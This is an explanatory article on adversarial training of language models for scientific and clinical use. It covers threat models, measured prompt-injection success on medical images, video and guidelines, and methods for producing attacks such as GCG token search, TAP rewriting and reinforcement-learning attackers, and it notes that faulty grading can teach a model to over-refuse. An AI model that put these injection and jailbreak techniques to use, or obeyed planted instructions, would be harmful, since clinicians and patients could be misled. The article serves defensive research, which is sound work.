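# Adversarial training of language models and its use in high-stakes scientific work

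## What adversarial training is

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, pair each with its correct answer, and train the model on them, usually mixed with ordinary data. Developers first used the method on image classifiers and now also apply it to language models that sort medical text or hold open-ended conversations.

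Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested BioBERT, a language model with 110 million parameters pre-trained on biomedical abstracts and papers. They had fine-tuned it to choose one of eight labels for how the disease and the treatment in a sentence are related. One sentence described a child who received antiepileptic drugs and a capsule of either placebo or methylphenidate. BioBERT correctly labelled it as mentioning only a treatment. An attack program then misspelt four words, including "received" and "placebo". Any reader would still understand the sentence, but BioBERT's label changed to "None".

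The misspelt sentence is an *adversarial example*: an input that someone finds by searching for a model's failures and whose correct answer they know. The program tries many small changes, checks the model's output after each, and keeps those that make the output worse, so its typos are the most damaging it could find rather than typical ones. The broader term *manipulated input* covers any input that a person has altered or written, by any method, to get a wrong or forbidden output.

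A model's resistance to manipulation can only be judged against a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In the BioBERT case, the attacker may misspell a few words and wants any wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if, for example, the attacker may replace the whole sentence, since that can always change the label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale of attacker knowledge from white-box, with full access to the model and its defences, to no-box, with neither knowledge nor direct access. Researchers mostly test under white-box conditions, since these permit the strongest attacks. Results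 obtained under different threat models should not be ranked together, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attack success rates.

Research on adversarial training commonly uses three measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that a model answers correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the same share for manipulated inputs. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that produce the output the attacker wanted. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) starts attacks only from inputs that the model gets right, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. If a model answers 90% of ordinary inputs correctly and attacks succeed on 40% of those correctly answered inputs, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

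### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and papers on language models still use their form. For a training set of N examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

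Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and the subscript i numbers the examples. The change to an input is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Dividing the sum of the N losses by N gives the average loss over the training set.

The inner step of the formula holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most, which is an attack on the current model. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input, which is ordinary training on harder examples. The two steps alternate throughout training because the old attack may no longer be the worst one after the weights change.

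For images, S usually lets every pixel move by at most a small amount ε. Mądry and colleagues solved the inner step with projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ gives the direction that increases the loss. The algorithm repeatedly moves every pixel a step of size α in that direction, then uses the projection Π to bring any pixel that has left the permitted range back into it.

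A model with a near-zero loss under every change in S is safe from every attack in S. This guarantee covers nothing outside S, and it depends on the inner step finding the true worst case. A search returns only the worst change it found, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the one that training has lowered. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though the researchers concede that isolated worse points could exist. This is good evidence for gradient attacks on small image networks, but it does not carry over to text.

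### Why text is harder than images

Attacks are harder to optimise for text than for images, because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly but a word has to be replaced with another. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A gradient still indicates which way to move those numbers, but the resulting point generally doesn't match any token. An attacker who needs real text therefore has to try substitutions, and the number of possible substitutions is practically endless. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this kind of optimisation as close to random search and report that attacks written by people are still better than automated ones at finding the worst inputs. The inner step of adversarial training, which searches for attacks,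 is therefore weak, and the model trains against milder attacks than a determined person would write.

Preserving meaning is the other difficulty. The limit on pixel changes keeps them invisible, so an image's correct label stays the same, but readers can always tell two different sentences apart. Morris and colleagues audited TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms. In one film review it changed "riveting" to "baffling", and the classifier's switch from positive to negative counted as a successful attack, although negative was by then a fair reading of the sentence. Human judges rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 stood for "agree". TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28 and those of a rival method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its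 success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common word-substitution methods also produced a large fraction of replacements that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning.

Besides inflating a statistic, such mistakes can teach the model wrong answers, because the altered sentence keeps its old label when it is used for training. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, training on TextFooler's examples lowered the model's accuracy, but training on examples from the stricter version did not.

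Loose synonyms are even more likely to change the meaning of medical text. In another example from Moradi and Samwald, BioBERT had to classify whether some heart findings imply that a patient has an acute STEMI, a type of heart attack. The adversarial attack replaced "acute" with "severe", among other edits, and BioBERT's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral". Moradi and Samwald count this as an error, but "neutral" is a defensible answer because "acute" describes how suddenly an illness sets in, "severe" describes how bad it is, and the findings do not mention severity. Misspellings mostly avoid this problem, as long as a reader can restore the original word.

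### Keeping a label and avoiding an output

In the training described so far, each input has a correct label, and the aim is for the model to keep giving that label when the input is changed. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call this aim label invariance. They contrast it with output safety, the aim of training against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Under output safety, the model must not give the harmful response to any prompt, so it does not matter whether a change to the prompt preserves its meaning.

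This removes the natural limit on S. Rando and colleagues point out that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the right answer changes too. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change. In jailbreak research, a forbidden answer stays forbidden whatever the prompt, so S tends to become all possible text, and researchers have no agreed smaller set on which to compare two defences.

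The loss changes as well, because an open-ended model has no single correct output. *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a training method for generative models, sets out a loss with three terms, each averaged over its own data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x}) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here x̂ is the attacked prompt, ŷ is a harmful response to it, and y_s is a safe response, such as a refusal. The ordinary prompt is x, and y is a good answer to it. Lowering this loss makes the harmful response less likely and the safe response more likely, while preserving the model's normal behaviour on ordinary prompts. The last term is included because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is the safety-training counterpart of lost clean accuracy.

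Successful attacks are also counted differently for classifiers and jailbreaks. A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether free text is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model for this. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judge models count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A 20% attack success rate for typos and a 20% rate for jailbreaks therefore measure largely different things. Evidence that a biomedical classifier has learned to tolerate misspellings is not evidence that a generative model will resist jailbreaks, or the reverse.

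### From image classifiers to language models

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make an image network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Their method for finding such changes was too slow for routine use in training.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why small changes to an input can fool a network, and introduced a fast way to find such changes. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, choosing each direction so that all the shifts push the sum the same harmful way. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum moves by ε ×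 m × n, which is large when there are thousands of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The paper's fast gradient sign method finds these shifts with one gradient calculation, which is quick enough to repeat at every step of training.

They then trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. The error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left that rate between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from searching for damaging changes rather than from just altering the images. Accuracy on clean images also improved slightly, though later work has not always found this. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

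Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, extended the method to text by perturbing embeddings. They said this was no longer a defence, since an attacker would presumably have no access to the embeddings. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and the error rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%. Some of the literature on adversarial training is similarly about accuracy and has little to do with attackers.

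Mądry and colleagues followed in 2017 with a stronger, repeated search. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, even though the limit on the attacker was fully specified.

In the same year, Jia and Liang attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph (*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, 2017). Since changing one word can change what a paragraph means, they left the original text unchanged and added a sentence that resembled the question without answering it. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The human score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when one such sentence, picked at random, was added. These models failed to distinguish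 a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. BioBERT had the opposite weakness of treating two sentences with the same meaning as different.

Jia and Liang also trained one of the models on their attack, which raised its score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2%, only slightly above the 34.3% it scored without the extra training. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a handful of names. Nearly a decade later, Hu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in safety training, where a model may refuse a complex optimised attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

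Developers now mostly use adversarial training on generative models, to make them resist jailbreaks and *prompt injections* (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a paper or a web page). Some of this training uses discrete attacks, which are made of text, and some uses continuous attacks, which alter embeddings or hidden states and take much less computation.

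## Choosing which manipulations a scientific system must withstand

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of change that its developers include in the set S, so they have to choose S before they search for attacks. If they choose poorly, the model will resist attacks nobody would attempt and fail on likely ones. Developers of a scientific or clinical system start by identifying who can alter what the model reads: the user, whoever wrote the documents it retrieves, and the suppliers of its records and tools. In the threat model, they then specify what each of these people can change and which outputs count as failures.

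### Who can alter the input, and what counts as failure

Users of a clinical assistant control the questions it receives. Most are not trying to fool it, but they mistype words, misremember the names of tests and repeat claims they have read. An answer based on a false premise can harm a patient whatever the user intended, so a threat model for medicine has to cover honest mistakes as well as attacks.

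Someone who writes a paper controls all its text, including any hidden from human readers, but normally does not control the user's question or the other search results. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker, who compromises the tools of an AI agent (a model that searches, runs programs or takes other actions by itself). This attacker can feed the agent poisoned search results and fabricated references. Comparing one paper with another is a sensible check against a single dishonest author, but gives little protection when both papers came through the compromised search.

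Tool suppliers can do more lasting damage, because a poisoned tool can affect an agent's work for as long as the agent uses it, whereas a poisoned paper affects only the queries that retrieve it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers attackers who change a tool's parameters or description, insert hidden logic or redirect its output.

Medical records also pass between organizations. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside radiology practice may send a scan to a hospital on an unprotected disc, and the hospital may then send it to a commercial model run by another company. Someone with access to the scan at either point can add an instruction to it, and a malicious browser extension could alter the accompanying prompt. These attacks don't require access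 to the model itself, so keeping its weights secret does not prevent them.

Failure needs a definition that two assessors would apply the same way. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five language models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it counted as a failure. They also sorted errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, because an invented treatment protocol and an invented citation lead a clinician to do different things. A developer can set a separate error limit for each tier, with a much lower one for clinical errors.

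### A worked example: screening papers for a systematic review

A systematic review gathers every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. Suppose a team is reviewing dietary risk factors for colorectal cancer and will accept only case-control studies, which compare people with a disease to people without it. An assistant reads each title and abstract and answers "include" or "exclude". Team members then read the full text of the included papers.

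The two possible errors have different costs. A wrongly included paper wastes some reading time, but a wrongly excluded one disappears from the review and nobody looks at it again. A simple threat model for the assistant might look like this:

| Who | What they can change | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the review team | Wording of the criteria, through typing errors or loose terms | A different decision on the same paper |
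| Author of a candidate paper | Title, abstract and full text, including invisible text | Inclusion of the author's ineligible paper, or a changed decision on another paper |
| Supplier of the bibliographic database | Any abstract or label, and which papers appear at all | Exclusion or absence of an eligible paper |

Authors have a motive to manipulate the assistant, since inclusion brings citations and influence over the review's conclusion. An author could plant an instruction to the assistant in invisible text. If the assistant reads abstracts in batches, that instruction might also affect its decisions on competitors' papers. Clusmann and colleagues tested a similar attack with medical images by placing the instruction in the image before the one they wanted the model to misread. This did less harm overall than placing it in the target image or the prompt. The team can prevent instructions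 in one abstract from affecting decisions on others, without any model training, by starting a new session for each abstract.

Training cannot solve every problem in the table. If an author falsely describes a study as case-control, the abstract may contain nothing that reveals this. The assistant also cannot assess a paper that is missing from the database. The threat model should list such cases as outside the scope of training and assign them to another check, such as reading the full text or searching a second database.

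The assistant also has to cope with ordinary variation in how papers describe their subjects. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested whether a classifier of study designs relies on topic words that are irrelevant to study design. In 33,205 test articles, they replaced every disease, drug, body part and similar term they could identify with a different concept of the same type. They also deleted, inserted and swapped words at random. The classifier then missed 25.41% of the labels it had previously got right. For randomised controlled trials, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.192.

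These changes were not chosen for their ability to fool the classifier, so a deliberate search for ones that do would probably reduce its performance more. But some of the drop may come from text that even a person would struggle to read, such as an altered sentence that mentions a "malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV".

### Measured vulnerability by kind of manipulation

Inserting a fabricated detail is the easiest manipulation, because anyone who can type a question can do it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on 300 simulated clinical cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a test for "serum neurostatin"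 and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted it as a failure when a model elaborated on the invented detail.

Without a cautionary prompt, the models' failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding one lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness of a model's output, made no significant difference, so the models were accepting the false premise in their most probable answers, not just in unlucky samples.

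Planted instructions can change a diagnosis even when the user's question is harmless. Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They added an instruction to report the organ as healthy and made 594 attacks on four models. All four missed many more lesions:

| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
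|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues give GPT-4o's attack success rate as 67%, which is the rise in its miss rate. Morris and colleagues' definition, which excludes inputs the model already got wrong, would give a higher figure. GPT-4o detected 78% of the lesions before the attack. If it still missed the other 22% afterwards, the attack reversed 67 of every 78 correct answers, or 86%.

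Making the instruction hard for people to see did not reliably weaken it. Tiny or low-contrast text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 58% to 33%.

Every image in that study contained a cancer, so it could measure missed lesions but not false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for both kinds of error, using 100 surgical video clips covering eight tasks. A planted text instruction lowered the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%, and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 21%. False text displayed throughout the video lowered their accuracy to 50% and 24%. When the text appeared only early in the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 71%, so a threat model for video should specify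 how long an attacker can interfere.

In a separate test on bleeding, Zhang and colleagues used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. On the clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL answered correctly 70% of the time, but only 3% of the time when text in the video falsely reported bleeding. Ten clips are too few for a precise estimate, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models have replaced those tested in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

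Similar attacks work in conversation. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* covers 216 simulated dialogues between patients and three commercial models. Injections succeeded in 102 of 108 trials. Two models failed every time, and the third resisted in 6 of its 36 trials. Some injections supported unsafe advice with fake meta-analyses and guidelines.

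A poisoned source need not contain an instruction at all. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, asked 21 models to choose the more trustworthy of two clinical guideline excerpts. One was authentic and the other was a copy with a single adversarial change. Across 500 cases and 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered copy 40.6% of the time. Since guessing would pick it half the time, this is only slightly better than chance. Their success depended heavily on what had changed:

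| Change to the guideline | Authentic version chosen |
|---|---:|
| Marked as an outdated version | 93% |
| Fabricated citation added | 66% |
| Instruction to the model added | 62% |
| Recommendation reversed | 60% |
| False endorsement added | 57% |
| Patient group changed | 54% |
| Allergy information removed | 54% |
| Contraindication removed | 54% |
| Dose altered | 52% |
| Safety warning removed | 42% |

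The models easily recognised an old version label but did little better than guessing on doses, allergies and contraindications, where a mistake could injure a patient. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* reports high failure rates for the four safety-critical changes, although its abstract gives a range of 54.2% to 61.7% and the appendix figures above imply 46% to 58%.

The order of the excerpts mattered more than their content. Models chose the first excerpt in 72.7% of cases. Their accuracy was 82.3% when the authentic version came first but 36.7% when the altered one did. GPT-4o-Mini chose the first excerpt 96% of the time, so its overall accuracy of 52.8% barely measures its ability to detect tampering.

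This bias may also explain why the models did worse than chance on removed warnings. Eleven of the 21 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, scored exactly 40% on these cases. A model that noticed no difference and always picked the first excerpt would score 40% if the altered copy came first in 60% of the cases. The 42% average is therefore better evidence that the models overlooked missing warnings than that they preferred guidelines without them.

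### The label-preservation problem

Gorenshtein and colleagues altered doses and warnings on purpose, but automatic attacks can change a text's clinical meaning by accident, which makes its original label wrong.

In the heart-attack example, Moradi and Samwald present the altered text as preserving the meaning, although the adversarial attack changed "ST elevation" to "ST increase" and "acute STEMI" to "severe STEMI". ST elevation is the standard name for a pattern on an electrocardiogram, and STEMI is short for ST-elevation myocardial infarction. The changes therefore make both the diagnosis and the finding that supports it less clear.

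Moradi and Samwald's word-level attacks included filters meant to prevent such changes. One of these attacks, TextFooler, first finds the words that most affect the model's answer. It then looks for replacements with similar vectors, which Moradi and Samwald had computed from biomedical papers, and keeps those with the same part of speech. Finally, it discards any altered sentence that a BioBERT model rates as too different from the original.

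These filters can miss important distinctions. Word vectors of this kind are close together when the words appear in similar contexts, and "acute" and "severe" both often come before the name of a disease. Even opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" share many contexts. The final filter relies on a language model, which can also get meaning wrong. In another of Moradi and Samwald's examples, BioBERT gave two patient notes a similarity score of 3 out of 5 after an attack added misspellings, although the correct score was 4.5.

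Training on the altered STEMI text with its old label, "entailment", would teach a model that the findings imply a severe heart attack. One such example might have little effect, but if the adversarial attack often replaces "acute" with "severe", the model can lower its training loss by treating the words as equivalent. A screening assistant that had learned this might accept a trial on severe asthma (a long-term condition that is hard to control) for a review of acute asthma (sudden attacks).

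Moradi and Samwald's models improved slightly on ordinary test data after adversarial training, so any wrong labels did no obvious general damage. But an ordinary test would reveal this fault only if it contained enough cases where the correct answer depends on the difference between the two words.

The correct label also depends on the question. Ming and colleagues replaced "colorectal cancer" with an advanced bladder cancer in a sentence about case-control studies. The study design stayed the same, so their classifier should have given the same answer. But the assistant for the colorectal cancer review described above should exclude the altered paper, because it is about the wrong disease. Developers therefore need a separate label for each criterion. If they keep the original "include" label because the study design has not changed, they will train the assistant to ignore the disease.

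### Testing what a model should ignore and what it should notice

A scientific system has to give the same answer after some changes to its input and a different answer after others. Typos and true synonyms belong to the first group, while changes to a dose, a negation or a unit often belong to the second. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its group. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by two letters but mean high and low blood pressure, and changing "mg" to "mcg" divides a dose by a thousand. A program that makes typos for training should leave numbers, units and prefixes like these alone, or it may teach the model to overlook them.

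Developers can measure both abilities with matched pairs. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an original text x, whose correct answer is y. One altered text, x_s, keeps the same correct answer, and another, x_c, has a new correct answer, y′. Two rates then describe the model:

$$\text{Survival}=P\big(f(x_s)=y \mid f(x)=y\big)$$

$$\text{Following}=P\big(f(x_c)=y' \mid f(x)=y\big)$$

The survival rate and the following rate are both calculated only on originals that the model answered correctly. The survival rate is how often the model keeps the right answer after a harmless change, and the following rate is how often it switches to the new right answer after a change that alters it. A screening assistant that includes every paper has a survival rate of 100%, but its following rate is zero when the meaningful changes make papers ineligible. For a classifier, the attack success rate on harmless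 changes is 1 minus the survival rate, so a low attack success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that it ignores its input.

For the colorectal cancer review, suitable pairs would include:

| Original | Altered | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "case-control" | "case-contorl" | Still include |
| "colorectal cancer" | "large intestine cancer" | Still include |
| "colorectal cancer" | "bladder cancer" | Exclude: wrong disease |
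| "a case-control study" | "not a case-control study" | Exclude: wrong design |

The same method works for clinical advice. Gorenshtein and colleagues give the example of changing enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 1 mg/kg every 12 hours to 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours. This raises the daily dose from 2 to 4.5 mg/kg, so a system asked to calculate the daily dose from a prescription should change its answer to match.

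Experts have to confirm the expected answers. One specialist can write the smallest edit that should change the answer, and a second can answer from the altered text without seeing the original or the proposed label. If they disagree, the pair is ambiguous and should not go into the test. Training sets are usually too large for this. The medical inference data in Moradi and Samwald's study, for example, had 11,232 training pairs before any attacks. Experts can check a random sample instead. If they find no wrong labels among 300 altered examples, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%.

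*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with each of 32 sociodemographic labels and once with no label, and asking the same four questions every time. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed worse on several measures. Experts need to decide whether any of the labels should affect the medical answer before counting every difference as an error.

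A high following rate can be a weakness when the altered text is a poisoned guideline. A system should use a new dose if a clinician has updated the prescription, but not if an attacker has changed the guideline, and the wording may be identical in both cases. Matched pairs can show whether the model responds to a changed dose, but the system needs information about the text's source, such as a verified publisher and version, to decide whether to trust that dose.

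## Producing the attacks to train on

Once developers have chosen the manipulations that a model must withstand, they need examples of them, often thousands. People or another language model can write these, or a program can make them by editing text. Developers can also train a model specifically to attack. All these methods rely on trial and error, because nobody can reliably tell from reading an input whether a given model will fail on it.

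### The search loop

An attack search repeats four steps. A generator proposes a manipulated input, and a filter discards it if it breaks the rules of the threat model. If the input passes, the target model processes it, and a program or a judge model scores the result. Inputs that made the target fail go into the training set, and in most methods the scores also guide the next proposals.

For the assistant that screens papers for a review of case-control studies, the generator could propose text to hide in the abstract of an ineligible paper. The filter would reject any text that falsely described the study as case-control, because the threat model leaves such false descriptions to other checks. A proposal would succeed if the assistant answered "include".

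The filter for attacks on classifiers mainly checks that the meaning has survived, and it often does this badly, as Morris and colleagues found with synonyms. For generative models, it mainly checks that a real attacker could carry out the attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. In each task it could change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models checked its attacks, and invalid ones earned no reward. The researchers also rejected jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

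Scoring errors can do as much harm as wrong labels. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the target model had instructions not to output Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A model trained on many such cases could learn to refuse ordinary requests.

### Edits, gradient search and rewriting

Automatic character and word edits take the least work to produce, but a program can't try every combination. If each word of a 250-word abstract has 20 possible substitutes, there are 5,000 ways to change one word and about 12 million ways to change two. TextFooler therefore replaces only the most influential words. Ranking the words takes about 250 queries, and trying 20 substitutes for each of five words takes another 100. This is little work for a small classifier such as BioBERT, and the program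 needs only the model's output scores. However, a program limited to typos and synonyms can't add a distracting sentence or plant an instruction.

Templates are similarly easy to produce for prompt injection. A person writes a few fixed wordings, and a program inserts the attacker's goal into them. These templates work poorly against models trained to resist such attacks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of known templates on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore planted instructions. The combination succeeded in 7% of attempts, averaged over 13 datasets.

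Gradient-guided token search needs the model's weights. The best-known method, GCG, starts with an arbitrary string of tokens in the input and a chosen output, such as the tool call the attacker wants. For each position in the string, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make that output more likely. The estimate is rough for whole tokens, so GCG tests a sample of the promising replacements on the model. It keeps the best one and repeats the process with the updated string.

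Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that GCG succeeded in 32% of test cases on an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while a hand-written template succeeded in 46%. GCG did better than the template on Meta-SecAlign-8B, with 21% against 3%, but strings found on open models worked only 1% of the time on GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. Agents pose a further difficulty because they alternate between writing text and calling tools, and a gradient cannot pass through a tool call (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*).

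Another language model can instead rewrite an attack until it works, which doesn't require access to the target model's weights. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several versions and a judge model scores how close each came to the goal. The attacker model then rewrites the best versions and drops the rest. Genetic search also builds new attacks from old ones, but keeps a more varied collection by saving the best attack in each of many categories. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

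The number of agent runs needed for rewriting rises quickly because each task needs its own search. He et al. allowed TAP up to 250 attempts per task. On their 560 practice tasks, TAP could have required 140,000 agent runs and produced at most 560 successful attacks, since each search stops at its first success. They therefore used TAP and genetic search only for testing.

### Human attackers

People can change their whole approach when an attack fails and use knowledge that no template contains. One classification of human methods, summarised in *SoK* (2026), has five categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including encoded text, invented emergencies and fiction. Some entries are really search tactics, such as asking the model to generate its answer again.

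Finding attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so the resulting datasets are small. Redwood Research, for example, paid contractors to find failures in a classifier that detects violent text. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit to the patterns in a small dataset and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Wallace and colleagues also compared human and automated attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and better when it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red did best. But the competition had already supplied the scenarios and goals. The researchers acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and developers of a new clinical system still need people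 to look for these.

### Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. OpenAI chose this method to train an automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent because the harmful tasks, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, take many steps, and it is clear only at the end whether an attack has worked. Training the attacker takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it can write an attack for a new task without a new search.

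The two published tools RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues, and PISmith, by Yin and colleagues, both build on an algorithm called GRPO. For each task, the attacker model writes a group of attacks. Attack i receives a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attacks succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. At first, this happens with almost every group when the target model is well defended.

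RL-Hammer gets around this by training an attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, with partial reward for beating only one. An attacker trained only on an undefended Llama model never succeeded against GPT-4o. Adding GPT-4o as the second target raised the attacker's success rate to 98%. Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since an attacker doesn't need to stay good at other work. They trained on one server with 310 attack goals, eight attempts per goal and 40 passes through the data, or about 99,000 attacks.

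PISmith uses only the defended target but changes the training in two ways. When successes are rare, it rewards more varied wording and gives those successes up to about five times their usual weight. After training on 100 examples, its attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer, 11% for TAP and 5% for plain GRPO. The rate fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight.

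Developers also have to choose what to reward. *Learning to Inject* (2026) combines two signals, whether the agent carried out the injected task and whether it also finished the user's task. Rewarding both favours attacks that a user is less likely to notice. A developer can observe both signals in a test environment, while an outside attacker can often observe only the first.

The main weakness of these attackers is repetition. One of Wen and colleagues' attackers put the same polite sentences around any goal, so a fixed template could have replaced it. They tried four rewards for diversity, but the attacker often earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start. One reliable trick is enough for someone who only wants to break into a system, but thousands of copies of it may add very little to a developer's training data.

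### More successful attacks, weaker defence

He et al. tested whether an attack tool that finds more successful attacks also provides better training data. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 560 practice tasks involving shopping, software repositories and everyday errands. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282, although it was allowed twice as many attempts (32,000 against 16,000).

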